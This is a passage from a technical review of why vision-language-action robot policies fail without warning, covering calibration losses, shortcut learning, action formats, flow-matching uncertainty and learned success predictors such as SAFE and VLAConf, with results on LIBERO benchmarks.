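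Average task success fell from 58% to 55%. Godwin trained three versions that differed only in their random seed, and they succeeded in 58, 54 and 53 of the 100 test rollouts. The difference is small enough to be chance, but a real drop would not be surprising, because the same probabilities also choose the robot's movements. A policy can become less confident without changing its choice, because scaling all the scores behind the probabilities by the same positive factor doesn't change which bin is most probable. The CalVLA loss doesn't restrict training to such changes.

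A simpler alternative is to leave the policy unchanged and train a linear probe on its internal activations. Trained on the same outcome labels, the probe had an AUROC of 0.644. CalVLA's score, based on the average token probability, had an AUROC of 0.739, but the 95% interval for the difference includes zero (–0.011 to 0.202), so this result doesn't establish that CalVLA is better. On the 50 arrangements used to choose settings, the probe had the higher AUROC, 0.703 to 0.630.

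The probe's result also qualifies the theoretical argument, because OpenVLA's internal activity contained some information about success after training on imitation alone, even though hardly any of it reached the token probabilities. Godwin gives no separate results for the ten tasks, so both the probe and CalVLA may partly be picking up which tasks are hard.

CalVLA ran all its test rollouts in ordinary LIBERO-10 scenes, so it provides no evidence about distribution shift, where a link between confidence and success learned in familiar scenes might not hold. Godwin did not measure calibration either.

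### Familiarity as an accidental warning

The loss doesn't guarantee how a policy's confidence will behave on unfamiliar observations, but that confidence can still be a useful warning. If the policy's probabilities happen to spread out in unfamiliar situations, and it tends to fail there, low confidence will predict failure even though the policy was never trained on outcomes. Something like this may explain why OpenVLA's average entropy predicted failure well on the Spatial suite in Tang and colleagues' tests, though not on LIBERO-10.

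Rewording the instruction tests more directly whether confidence tracks familiarity. Li, Tan and colleagues ran OpenVLA on three paraphrases of the instruction at every step and executed the action with the highest average log probability. This succeeded in 57.6% of rollouts, ten percentage points more than with a single paraphrase, although the gain is no longer clear after allowing for variation between tasks. They then added the original instruction as a fourth option. OpenVLA had trained on that exact wording, but the wording produced the highest-confidence action at only 37% of steps, compared with 25% by chance.

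The imitation loss can't be the whole explanation, because UniVLA is underconfident and OpenVLA is overconfident, though both learned from demonstrations. Zollo and Zemel suggest that architecture and training objective may both affect how calibration relates to task success.

Familiarity with the training data can be more useful when engineers check it directly. Larchenko and colleagues noticed that their robot sometimes closed its gripper by accident and got stuck, because the demonstrations never showed how to continue from there. They added a rule that detects gripper states absent from the training data and corrects them without using the policy's confidence.

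### Shortcuts and narrow data

A policy may also fail because the wrong cue was enough to predict the demonstrated action in its training data. Machine-learning researchers call this shortcut learning. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied how it arises when developers combine robot datasets from different laboratories. Three policies trained on one such mixture, Open X-Embodiment, were told to "put the spoon on the towel" in a simulated scene. All three instead tried to pick up a coke can, a task from a different part of the mixture.

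Their analysis separates what should determine the movement, such as the instruction and the object's position ($u$), from what should not, such as the camera viewpoint ($v$). Suppose two equally large datasets share no values of either. If $C$ is the total entropy in bits of $u$ and $v$ within the two datasets, the normalised mutual information between $u$ and $v$ across the combined data is

$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{4}{C+4}.$$

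If each dataset has one task and one viewpoint, $C=0$ and the result is 1, so the viewpoint alone is enough to identify the task. If each dataset has four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints, $C=8$ and the result falls to one third.

Xing and colleagues tested this on a physical arm with two cameras. They fine-tuned π0 on one object seen from the first camera and another object seen from the second, then swapped the pairing. π0 succeeded in 20% of these attempts, often because it carried out the task it had learned from that viewpoint instead of the one for the object in front of it. After they added demonstrations of a third object from both cameras, success on the swapped pairings rose to 75%, and the viewpoint errors disappeared. Generating artificial images of each object from the other viewpoint instead raised success from 20% to 55%.

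More varied training data doesn't help if the variation is tied to the task. In simulation, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint. The success rate of MiniVLA, a small policy similar to OpenVLA, dropped to zero on new pairings of task and viewpoint, because each viewpoint again identified its task.

The physical experiment improved the policy by changing its training data while still training it by imitation. Additional training on paraphrases likewise made OpenVLA less sensitive to wording. This is strong evidence that narrow data cause many of the failures, but neither experiment measured whether the policy was less confident in the failures that remained. Shortcuts could plausibly make failures more silent. For example, a policy that chooses the task by viewpoint alone ignores the instruction, so it would treat a familiar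 viewpoint with the wrong instruction as a normal input.

### Policies trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning lets a policy practise a task and makes actions that lead to higher reward more likely. Comparing policies trained this way with policies trained by imitation is a natural way to test whether imitation causes silent failure. In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained OpenVLA on simulated pick-and-place tasks either by imitation or with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The imitation version learned from 16,000 demonstrations, beyond which adding more of the same kind did not improve it. The table shows the success rates in percent.

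| Condition | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 78.1 | 93.8 |
| New starting pose for the robot | 33.9 | 79.7 |
| Object moves during the rollout | 28.6 | 74.5 |
| New object | 45.3 | 71.4 |
| Strong image noise | 50.5 | 66.7 |
| Strong overlaid textures | 55.7 | 63.0 |

The two policies differed most when the robot's pose or the object's position changed. The reinforcement-learned policy recovered from failed grasps, while the imitation policy continued despite position errors. Under strong visual disturbances, both lost roughly a third of their normal success rate. During practice, the reinforcement-learned policy had encountered many arm positions and failed grasps, but not these disturbances. Its advantage may therefore come from a wider range of experience as much as from the reward. Interactive imitation, in which an expert labels the right action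 in states the policy itself reaches, would separate the two explanations, but the study did not include it.

PPO also trains a value function, an added output that estimates future reward from the current state. In this experiment the robot earned 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1.0 for placing it, so the estimate should mostly reflect the chance of success. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues use such estimates to train success predictors. Liu, Gao and colleagues did not test whether their value function, or the policy's token probabilities, predicted failures.

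Other developers now also train on failures. According to *How to Utilize Failure Demo Data?* (2026), π\*0.6, a later model in the π0 series, learns from demonstrations, expert corrections and its own attempts, using values estimated from success and failure. *RePO-VLA* (2026) describes a policy trained on successful, failed and recovered attempts, but limits its claims to the kinds of failure observed. Its tests included slipped grasps and misaligned grippers, but not severe occlusion or major perception errors.

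Rewarding success does not by itself make action probabilities informative. For a single decision, let $q(a)$ be the chance of success after action $a$. The expected success rate is

$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid o)\,q(a),$$

which is highest when the policy puts all its probability on the best action. If one grasp works 30% of the time and the only alternative works 25% of the time, the optimal policy chooses the first with probability 1. Its native confidence is then 1 and its success rate 0.30. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves a similar result for language models: unless training also rewards varied output, the optimum puts all the probability on one correct response.

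Robot policies show signs of the same narrowing. *ExToken* (2026) reports that OpenVLA-OFT's rollouts became steadily more alike during reinforcement learning on the LIBERO-Object suite, while its success rate levelled off below what the policy could achieve. The experiment measured how similar the movements were rather than token probabilities, but a monitor that used agreement between attempts as its measure of confidence would have shown confidence still rising after success stopped improving.

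## Analysis of action formats: what tokens and flow matching leave to read as confidence

Besides imitation training, the action format (the form in which a policy outputs its movements) may help explain why a policy's confidence is a poor guide to success. Zollo and Zemel suggested it as a possible reason why their four policies were calibrated so differently. The format affects how high a confidence score is, and some formats produce no score. There is much less evidence that a different format would make failures less silent.

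### Five ways to output a movement

The simplest format is OpenVLA's equal bins, for which Yi, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?*, give the general formula. If a coordinate ranges from $\ell$ to $u$ and there are $B$ bins, each bin has width $\Delta=(u-\ell)/B$, and a movement $a$ within the range gets the bin number

$$z=1+\left\lfloor\frac{a-\ell}{\Delta}\right\rfloor.$$

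The robot executes the centre of the chosen bin, so rounding changes a movement by at most half a bin.

Binning uses one token per coordinate, so a chunk of fifty movements with seven coordinates each would need 350 tokens. Tokenizers such as FAST shorten the sequence by transforming the whole chunk before rounding it, as *Hermite Curves as Trajectory Priors for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) explains. NORA also uses compressed chunk tokens. Each compressed token mixes information from all the coordinates, so an operator can't read off a separate confidence for the gripper.

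UniVLA's four tokens are latent codes that represent a movement only in combination, and with 16 options for each, there are $16^4=65{,}536$ combinations. A policy that spread its probability evenly over each token's options would have a native confidence of 0.06 with UniVLA's codes and 0.004 with OpenVLA's bins, so the same score can mean different things for the two policies.

Regression policies such as OpenVLA-OFT predict actions without tokens, outputting one value for each coordinate. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile Head for Vision-Language-Action Models*, note that training on squared error pushes this value toward the mean of the demonstrated movements, while training on absolute error pushes it toward the median. Either way, the policy outputs no probabilities for alternative values.

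Flow matching, the method behind π0, learns to turn noise into movements. For each training example, one takes a demonstrated chunk $a$, draws random noise $\epsilon$ and a time $s$ between 0 and 1, and mixes them:

$$x_s=(1-s)\,\epsilon+s\,a.$$

The network $v_\theta$ receives the mixture and the observation $o$ and learns the velocity that leads from the noise to the demonstration:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|v_\theta(x_s,s,o)-(a-\epsilon)\big\|^2.$$

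If the noise for one coordinate is –0.5 and the demonstrated value is 1.5, the correct velocity is 2, and the mixture is 0 a quarter of the way from the noise to the demonstrated value. To generate a movement, the policy draws fresh noise and moves it along the predicted velocity in a few steps. π0 uses ten steps, and the 552-billion-parameter policy in *ScaleVLA* (2026) uses four.

Some policies combine formats. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), π0.5 first learns to output FAST tokens and gets its flow-matching component in a later training stage.

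### Confidence and bin width

Suppose that demonstrators' movements along one coordinate follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that a policy has learned this distribution perfectly. If the mean lies at the centre of a bin of width $w$, the probability of that bin is

$$P=2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{w}{2\sigma}\right)-1,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The bin holds 38% of the probability when it is one standard deviation wide and 95% when it is four wide.

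OpenVLA's bin widths depend on the range of movements in its training data. In the earlier invented example, a range of 2 cm either way gave bins 0.16 mm wide. If the demonstrators' movements had a standard deviation of 0.16 mm, the top bin would hold 38% of the probability. If the dataset included enough larger movements to stretch the range to 8 cm either way, the bins would be about 0.6 mm wide and the top one would hold 95%. The task would be no safer, and the extra rounding would hardly matter for putting a bowl on a plate.

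Confidence also depends on where the bin edges fall. If the mean were on the boundary between two of the wider bins, each would hold 50% of the probability, so shifting the movement by 0.3 mm could cut confidence from 95% to 50%.

*ActionCodec* (2026) argues that the tokenizer determines the entropy of the correct tokens, which sets the lowest loss a policy can reach. Two perfectly trained policies with different tokenizers can therefore have different confidence in the same movement.

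Bin width distorts the level of confidence more than it distorts the ranking of movements by confidence. For any fixed bin width, the most likely token usually has a lower probability when movements are more varied. Platt scaling can correct the level for one policy, but an alarm threshold tuned for that policy may be useless for another with different bins.

Training choices can also shift the level of confidence. Yi and colleagues trained one of their token policies to give some probability to bins near the demonstrated one and capped the network's raw scores to limit its confidence. These changes raised the success rate by 2.1 percentage points in their simulated kitchen tasks, but the resulting probabilities may not match how often demonstrators chose each bin.

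### Combining seven probabilities

Suppose OpenVLA generates six of its seven action tokens with probability 0.99 and the seventh with probability 0.30. The average is 0.89, which is not the probability of any particular outcome. The product, 0.28, is the probability OpenVLA assigns to the whole movement, because each token's probability is conditional on the tokens before it.

Neither the average nor the product of the token probabilities is the robot's chance of success. If the uncertain token controls the gripper as it closes on a glass, that token's probability matters most, but averaging it with the others obscures it. The same uncertainty may be harmless while the empty gripper is still moving toward the glass, in which case the product is misleadingly low.

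The product of token probabilities also shrinks as sequences get longer. At 0.99 per token, it is 0.93 for seven tokens and 0.61 for 50. A policy that encodes its chunks in sequences of varying length would therefore seem less confident about the longer ones even if every token had the same probability. Averaging avoids this but can hide a single low-probability token, especially in a long sequence.

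### Two good routes

The earlier example of operators who steer round a bottle on either side shows another way confidence can differ from success. Suppose the top bin for sideways movement has a probability of 0.90 when everyone passes on the left. If half the operators pass on the right instead, the top probability falls to 0.45, although both routes succeed.

The size of the drop depends on how the policy generates its tokens. Suppose the routes differ only in two coordinates, sideways movement and wrist rotation, with no other variation. OpenVLA would give its chosen sideways movement a probability of 0.5. That choice settles the route, so the matching rotation would get a probability of 1, and the two tokens would average 0.75. A policy that predicts both tokens independently would give each a probability of 0.5, even though it learned each token equally well from the same demonstrations.

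Predicting tokens independently can also produce bad movements. The policy might combine the sideways movement for one route with the rotation for the other, which Yi and colleagues call factorization error. This error can occur even when every token's probability is correct. If "left" has a probability of 0.6 at one moment and "right" has 0.6 at the next, choosing the likelier token each time sends the arm left and then right, and the conflict can't be detected from either token's probability.

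In RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark, Yi and colleagues' policy succeeded in 27.1% of rollouts when it predicted all the tokens in a chunk independently, and in 42.8% when it conditioned each time step on the previous ones. This difference is the best evidence that a token format can itself cause failures. It doesn't apply directly to OpenVLA, which already generates its tokens in sequence.

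Regression has a different problem when there are two routes around an obstacle, because the average of left and right leads straight into it. Wang and colleagues trained several policies on two demonstrations that passed an obstacle on opposite sides. Their regression policies never succeeded with the obstacle present and always succeeded without it. A flow-matching policy also never succeeded with the obstacle present, even though it can in principle represent both routes.

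Such clean splits may be rare. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) sampled movements from flow-matching policies in three simulated tasks, at moments chosen to be ambiguous. In one task, the robot could push a T-shaped block equally well from either side, but all the samples went to the same side. The samples also formed a single cluster in each of the other two tasks. Movements near the centre of a cluster did not lead to better results than those at its edge.

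### Flow matching without a probability

A flow-matching policy has no token probabilities to read, because it goes from noise to movement without comparing alternatives. One can calculate a probability density for a finished movement, using

$$\log p(a\mid o)=\log p_0(\epsilon)-\int_0^1\nabla\!\cdot v_\theta(x_s,s,o)\,ds,$$

where $p_0$ is the density of the starting noise and the divergence $\nabla\!\cdot v_\theta$ measures how fast the flow pushes neighbouring points apart.

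Computing the exact divergence takes one derivative per number in the chunk at each sampling step. A chunk of 50 movements with seven coordinates each therefore needs 3,500 derivatives over ten sampling steps. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* rejects the calculation as too computationally demanding in high dimensions. Reinforcement learning has the same problem because its standard algorithms need the likelihood of each executed action. *π_RL* (2025) avoids it by reformulating how the policy generates movements.

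Even if computing the density took little compute, it would not give the probability of success. Densities can exceed 1, and they depend on the units. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 mm has a peak density of about 4 per millimetre, or 4,000 per metre. Converting a density to a probability requires choosing how large a range of movements to count as the same, which is the bin-width problem again. The resulting probability would still measure only how typical the movement is of the demonstrations.

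### What the spread of samples measures

A practical alternative is to generate several movements from different noise and measure how much they differ. *SAFE* (2025) tests the variance of these samples and their cluster entropy, which is calculated by grouping similar movements and measuring how the samples are spread across the groups. With ten samples, the cluster entropy is zero if all of them pass the bottle on the same side and 0.69 if five pass on the left and five on the right.

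*The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (Rao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically why this spread mainly reflects variation among demonstrators. The training loss is lowest when the samples follow the distribution of demonstrated movements for each observation. If every demonstrator moves the same way, all starting noise flows in straight lines to one movement, and the spread is zero. If demonstrators disagree, the paths bend and end in different places. Lack of data has no defined effect on the spread, which then depends on how the network extrapolates.

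Widely scattered samples can still be a useful sign that the policy is extrapolating. Rao and colleagues plotted π0.5's samples in an unfamiliar state, of a kind common in failures with unexpected collisions or jitter, and the samples ended far apart. But the samples also split into groups in ordinary situations, such as when the gripper was about to close on a mug and the exact timing was uncertain.

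The spread is therefore an unreliable warning. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* reports that the variance of five samples predicted π0.5's failures on LIBERO-PRO with an AUROC of 0.943 when objects in the Spatial suite had changed position. After the same kind of change in the Object suite, the AUROC was 0.484, slightly worse than guessing.

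Rao and colleagues also showed how to avoid repeated sampling by measuring how much the velocity changes along the path from noise to movement, using values the policy already computes. In their tests, this measure detected failures about as well as methods that need extra samples or training. But disagreement among demonstrators also bends the path, so the measure can't cleanly separate harmless variation from missing data.

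Wang and colleagues trained a regression policy to predict 21 quantiles of each coordinate, so its output includes a spread. In one rollout, the spread was narrow at some moments while the arm carried an object and wider when it grasped or placed one. They caution that this pattern doesn't show that the predicted distribution is accurate.

### Is the format to blame?

Zollo and Zemel found calibration patterns that give some reason to suspect that the compressed action formats of UniVLA and NORA weaken the link between token probabilities and success. They suggest that the loss trains coordinate tokens more directly than compressed ones, and that additional training objectives may also weaken this link.

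But different teams developed the four policies with different designs and training objectives, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the format. Calibration also varies widely within one format. OpenVLA's ECE was about six times as high on LIBERO-10 as on the Object suite, though it used 256 bins per coordinate on both.

Yi and colleagues compared action heads, the parts of a network that output movements, by attaching different ones to the same pretrained vision-language model and training them on the same eight datasets. In RoboCasa, the success rate was 53.9% for tokens refined over several steps, 52.7% for flow matching, 49.2% for independently predicted tokens and 38.8% for regression.

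They compared the heads on success, accuracy and how much the movement varied within a chunk, but not on calibration. No published study appears to have compared the calibration of different action formats with the same backbone and data.

Their experiment does show how easily a setting can change token probabilities. The 49.2% for independent tokens required guidance, a technique that amplifies the influence of the observation. It replaces the probability of bin $k$ with a value proportional to

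$$P(k\mid o)^{1+\lambda}\,P(k\mid\varnothing)^{-\lambda},$$

where $P(k\mid\varnothing)$ is the policy's prediction without the observation and $\lambda$ is the strength of the guidance. Suppose there are two bins, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 given the observation and 0.5 each without it. Guidance with $\lambda=2$, the strength behind the 49.2%, raises the first from 0.6 to 0.77. Success rose too, from 27.1%, so the extra confidence was partly justified. But nothing ties the two increases together, and the policy still failed about half the time.

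Other controlled comparisons also measured success. Pan and colleagues compared regression and flow matching on 28 benchmarks, including π0 on LIBERO, and found gaps of more than 5% on only a few tasks, mostly ones that required high precision. *Action-to-Action Flow Matching* (2026) found that both methods did well on a simulated box-closing task under training conditions, but flow matching did much better when the environment changed. The format may therefore affect how often a policy fails under distribution shift, but that is separate from whether the failures come with a warning.

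Action tokens can't be the whole cause of silent failure, because π0 and π0.5 generate actions by flow matching and also continue with hopeless movements. Policies that use tokens can still provide useful confidence estimates. Godwin's CalVLA made OpenVLA's token probabilities better at predicting failure without changing the action format.

Adding tokens to a flow-matching policy can provide a useful score. In *Enabling VLA Action Self-Verification via VLM Token Probability Bucketing*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained flow-matching policies to also predict tokens for the demonstrated movements. At each step, the policy generates 16 candidate chunks and executes the one whose tokens have the highest average log probability. For one policy, this raised average success on LIBERO from 93.2% to 96.8%. In a version without the added token training, picking a candidate at random gave no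 improvement.

Successful rollouts also had significantly higher scores than failed ones in every LIBERO suite, although a difference in averages doesn't show how well the score would separate individual rollouts. On physical robots with new instructions and object arrangements, choosing among candidates raised success by an average of 16.4 percentage points, but the best policy still succeeded in only 44% of attempts. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their score favors the most common demonstrated movement, which isn't always the best one, and that it means little for movements absent from the demonstrations.

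The training objective and narrow data are therefore better-supported explanations for silent failure than the action format. Recording the token probabilities and sample spread of Yi and colleagues' policies in altered scenes would test this more directly. The policies' training data include LIBERO-Plus, so the test would need changes from elsewhere, such as the swapped objects and new tasks in LIBERO-PRO.

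## Experiments with success predictors trained on internal states

Every VLA has internal states, including flow-matching policies, which have no token probabilities. A success predictor is a small added network that takes these states as input and estimates whether the current rollout will succeed. The policy stays frozen, so its movements don't change. The linear probe that Mahato and Ren fitted to OpenVLA is a simple success predictor. Larger experiments show that such predictors usually separate failures from successes better than simple averages of token probabilities do. There is much less evidence that they stay calibrated when conditions change.

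### SAFE

*SAFE* describes a single failure detector for many tasks, whereas most earlier detectors needed separate training for each task. The detector is a network with one or two layers. At each step, its input is the values in the policy's last layer, just before the policy turns them into tokens or a velocity. The detector adds less than a millisecond per step.

SAFE uses the final outcomes of rollouts as training labels, so nobody has to mark when a rollout went wrong. One version, SAFE-LSTM, has a memory of earlier steps and treats every step of a failed rollout as an example of failure. The other, SAFE-MLP, scores each step separately and adds up the scores. The sum can exceed 1, so it can rank rollouts but is not a probability of success.

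SAFE trains its detector on some tasks and tests it on others. In LIBERO, the paper cuts all rollouts of a task to the length of the shortest, so that a detector cannot score well merely by counting steps. The table shows the AUROC on the new tasks, with the best result from each group of output-based scores. π0-FAST is a version of π0 that generates compressed tokens.

| Policy and setting | Token probabilities | Sampled or successive movements | SAFE-MLP |
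|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | – | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| π0 (reimplemented), SimplerEnv | – | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| π0-FAST, physical Franka arm | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.64 |

SAFE clearly beat the token scores, but scores that compare movements did slightly better in two settings. Most of these movement scores require ten samples per step, which made π0 about 1.5 times slower and π0-FAST 2.2 times slower.

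On the physical arm, SAFE-MLP's AUROC was 0.87 for tasks in its training data but 0.64 for new ones. *SAFE* suggests that the physical tasks failed in more varied ways. When π0-FAST failed in LIBERO, its internal activity fell into one region regardless of the task, but in most of these failures the arm became unstable and moved out of the camera's view, which an operator would notice without a detector. On the physical arm, activity from failures and successes was much harder to tell apart.

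The LIBERO tasks also differ in difficulty, so a predictor could owe some of its AUROC to recognising hard tasks. The physical dataset rules this out because it has equal numbers of successes and failures for every task.

### How VLAConf counts similar demonstrations

SAFE needs many failed rollouts for training, whereas the main network in *VLAConf* learns only from the successful demonstrations that developers already used to adapt the policy to its tasks. It estimates how many demonstration steps resemble the robot's current state, on the assumption that success is more likely from states the demonstrations cover well.

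It does this by learning to predict coin flips. Each step of each demonstration gets 64 random labels, each +1 or –1, which then stay fixed. The network sees the policy's internal activity at that step and tries to predict the labels. Suppose $n$ steps have exactly the same internal activity. Their labels differ at random, so for any one of the 64 coins, the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of the $n$ flips:

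$$q=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{n}c_r.$$

The average of $q$ over many sets of flips is zero, but the average of its square is not:

$$\mathbb{E}[q^2]=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{r=1}^{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}[c_r c_s]=\frac{n}{n^2}=\frac{1}{n}.$$

Each flip multiplied by itself is 1, which gives $n$ terms of 1, and the product of two independent flips averages zero. The expected squared output is therefore 1 for a state that occurs once and 0.01 for a state that occurs 100 times. One coin would give a very noisy estimate, so VLAConf adds up the squares for all 64 coins.

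Real camera images almost never repeat exactly, but the network gives similar outputs for similar states, so $n$ becomes a rough count of similar demonstration steps. However, the derivation covers only states that occur in the demonstrations. For a state unlike any of them, the output depends on how the network extrapolates. If that output happened to be close to zero, the state would look very familiar despite being new. Whether the score rises under distribution shift therefore needs to be tested.

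The same state can also be normal at one moment and a bad sign at another. An open gripper is expected before a grasp, but not when the arm should be carrying something. The network therefore receives the current step number and uses it to rescale and shift its internal features.

The last stage turns the score into a probability. VLAConf takes the mean or maximum of the scores so far and applies Platt scaling, restricting $\alpha$ to zero or below so that a higher score never raises the estimated chance of success. Only this stage uses failures, and it uses them to fit $\alpha$ and $\beta$. With illustrative values of $\alpha = -4$ and $\beta = 3$, a score of 0.2 gives a 90% chance of success and a score of 1 gives 27%.

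### VLAConf in familiar conditions

For π0.5, *VLAConf* used 50 rollouts from each of three standard LIBERO suites to fit the probabilities and the other 450 to test them. The policy succeeds about 91% of the time, so each set of 50 contained only four or five failures. The table shows results halfway through each rollout, averaged over the three suites.

| Predictor | Failure AUROC | ECE | NLL | Brier score |
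|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLAConf | 0.876 | 0.062 | 0.255 | 0.068 |
| Logistic regression on internal activity | 0.731 | 0.056 | 0.253 | 0.072 |
| DeepSVDD | 0.571 | 0.057 | 0.342 | 0.096 |
| Average success rate | 0.500 | 0.017 | 0.336 | 0.094 |

DeepSVDD is a standard anomaly detector, also trained on successful demonstrations. Predicting the average success rate for every rollout gives the lowest ECE but doesn't identify which rollouts will fail. VLAConf has the worst ECE but is by far the best at ranking rollouts.

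Logistic regression is a weak baseline here because it had to learn a weight for every feature from the same 50 rollouts, only a handful of which were failures. The comparison is good evidence that VLAConf makes better use of very few failures, but not that it would beat a predictor trained on hundreds of rollouts, as SAFE was.

The AUROC of 0.876 may also be partly due to timing. For a successful rollout, "halfway" means half the time to its first success, so the scores for failed rollouts may come from later steps, as in Zollo and Zemel's comparison. VLAConf receives the step number, and few demonstrations reach those later steps, so its score could rise just because time has passed. Removing the step number worsened the Brier score for OpenVLA-OFT from 0.107 to 0.166 halfway through, but only from 0.161 to 0.169 before the first movement. This could happen either because the step number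 helps the network recognise the phase of the task or because it reveals the outcome. Cutting all rollouts to the same length, as SAFE's developers did, would help separate the two explanations.

### Recalibrating on the altered suites

*VLAConf* also covers LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus. For each kind of change, it refits $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to some labelled rollouts with that change, then tests on the rest. The table compares the resulting Brier scores with those of a baseline that always predicts the success rate for that kind of change. The baseline scores are calculated from the published success rates.

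| Benchmark | Policy | ECE during rollout | Brier during rollout | Brier before first movement | Brier from success rate alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-PRO | OpenVLA-OFT | 0.030 | 0.045 | 0.166 | 0.167 |
| LIBERO-PRO | π0.5 | 0.020 | 0.025 | 0.084 | 0.082 |
| LIBERO-Plus | OpenVLA-OFT | 0.031 | 0.033 | 0.173 | 0.173 |
| LIBERO-Plus | π0.5 | 0.043 | 0.041 | 0.145 | 0.143 |

Before the robot first moved, VLAConf predicted success no better than the success rate alone. It did far better once the rollout had started, although the doubt about timing applies to that result too.

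The low ECE values depend on the refitting. When LIBERO-PRO changed the task itself, π0.5's success rate fell to 3.5%. A predictor refitted on labelled rollouts from that condition can learn the new rate directly. If its confidence had stayed at the 91% from familiar conditions, its ECE would have been about 0.88. VLAConf reports no results without refitting, so it doesn't show how far the predictor's confidence would have fallen on its own.

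Refitting the predictor makes sense after a known and lasting change, such as moving a camera to a new mount, because someone can run a few dozen trials and label the outcomes. It doesn't help when a visitor bumps the camera and nobody notices. And by the time an operator has labelled enough trials to refit the predictor, they already know from those trials that the robot now fails most of the time.

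Even refitting didn't always work. With reworded instructions, π0.5 succeeded in 96.6% of rollouts, and VLAConf's ECE and Brier score during the rollout were both 0.034, the same as the failure rate. Its NLL was 0.94, while always predicting a 96.6% chance of success would have given about 0.15. These are almost exactly the scores a predictor would get by predicting certain success in every rollout, including the ones that failed. In that case, the monitor would have given no warning of the failures.

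The results may not carry over to other versions of π0.5. The version tested succeeded in 82% of LIBERO-PRO rollouts with moved objects, versus 28% in the CogACT2 comparison, and in 16% of LIBERO-Plus rollouts with a moved camera, versus 78%.

### Physical rollouts and a handover test

The 151 physical rollouts in *VLAConf* gave an average ECE of 0.104 over the three tasks. The Brier scores were 0.053 for placing the cup, 0.155 for the toy duck and 0.271 for folding the towel. Predicting each task's overall success rate for every attempt would have given lower, and therefore better, scores of 0.038, 0.153 and 0.250, though that rate is known only afterwards. *VLAConf* reports no AUROC for these rollouts, so there is no good evidence yet that its score can be used to predict which attempts will fail on a physical robot.

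A simulated experiment tested whether VLAConf's score is useful for deciding when to get help. In 300 rollouts of the LIBERO-Goal suite, π0.5 succeeded 88.7% of the time without help. When the score indicated high risk, a stronger policy took over for up to four chunks of movements and then handed control back. With help in 30 rollouts (10%), success rose to 94.7%, a gain of 18 successes. Helping in randomly chosen rollouts gave 89.7%. Using DeepSVDD to choose them gave 93.0%, and the difference between this and VLAConf's result could be due to chance.

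VLAConf's success rate fell to 92.0% when the stronger policy helped more often, in 30% of rollouts, and was 92.3% when it helped in all of them. The stronger policy succeeded 97.7% of the time when it did the whole task alone, so switching control back and forth may itself cause failures, which makes it valuable to choose the right moments for help.

The test was easier than real use in one respect, because it ranked complete, unassisted rollouts by their highest risk score and then provided help in the riskiest tenth. A working robot would need a threshold chosen in advance, since the risk scores for the rest of the rollout wouldn't be available yet.

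### The best success estimate is a value function

What should a success predictor output when a rollout is half finished? Francis-Meretzki and colleagues answer this by applying the Brier score at every step. Let $h_t$ be everything observed up to step $t$, and let $p$ be the chance that the rollout succeeds given $h_t$. If the predictor outputs $c$, its expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(c-Y)^2\mid h_t\big]=(c-p)^2+p(1-p).$$

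The second term doesn't depend on $c$, so the best output is $p$. If the only reward is 1 for success, $p$ is also the policy's expected future reward, which is its value function.

With this connection, methods for learning value functions can be used for calibration. The connection does not protect against distribution shift, because the value function is specific to one policy in one set of conditions, and moving the camera can change it.

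The method they borrow is temporal-difference training. SAFE-LSTM fits the prediction at every step to the final outcome. Temporal-difference training fits it to the prediction at the next step, and only the last prediction to the outcome:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\big[f(h_t)-\bar f(h_{t+1})\big]^2+\big[f(h_T)-Y\big]^2.$$

$\bar f$ is a copy of the predictor that updates less often, which keeps training stable. To see why temporal-difference training can help, suppose one rollout passes through an arm position that no other rollout reaches, then through a common state from which 90% of rollouts succeed, but happens to fail. A predictor trained on outcomes learns that the rare position leads to failure. Temporal-difference training gives the position a value near 0.9 because it uses the predicted value of the next state, which is learned from other rollouts too.

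Francis-Meretzki and colleagues retrained SAFE-LSTM this way and averaged the results over 21 random splits of the tasks. The table shows the results on tasks that were not in the predictor's training data.

| Policy and setting | Brier, trained on outcomes | Brier, temporal difference | AUROC, trained on outcomes | AUROC, temporal difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.255 | 0.218 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
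| UniVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.162 | 0.100 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.148 | 0.163 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.172 | 0.097 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| OpenVLA, physical WidowX | 0.213 | 0.153 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| π0-FAST, physical Franka | 0.288 | 0.215 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

The Brier score improved in five of the six settings, while AUROC clearly improved in only two. Most of the benefit therefore seems to be better calibration rather than better ranking. The results on the two physical datasets are the most convincing, because all rollouts of a task have the same length, so elapsed time can't reveal the outcome. On the Franka arm, the predictor trained on outcomes had a worse Brier score than the 0.250 it would have gotten by always predicting 50%.

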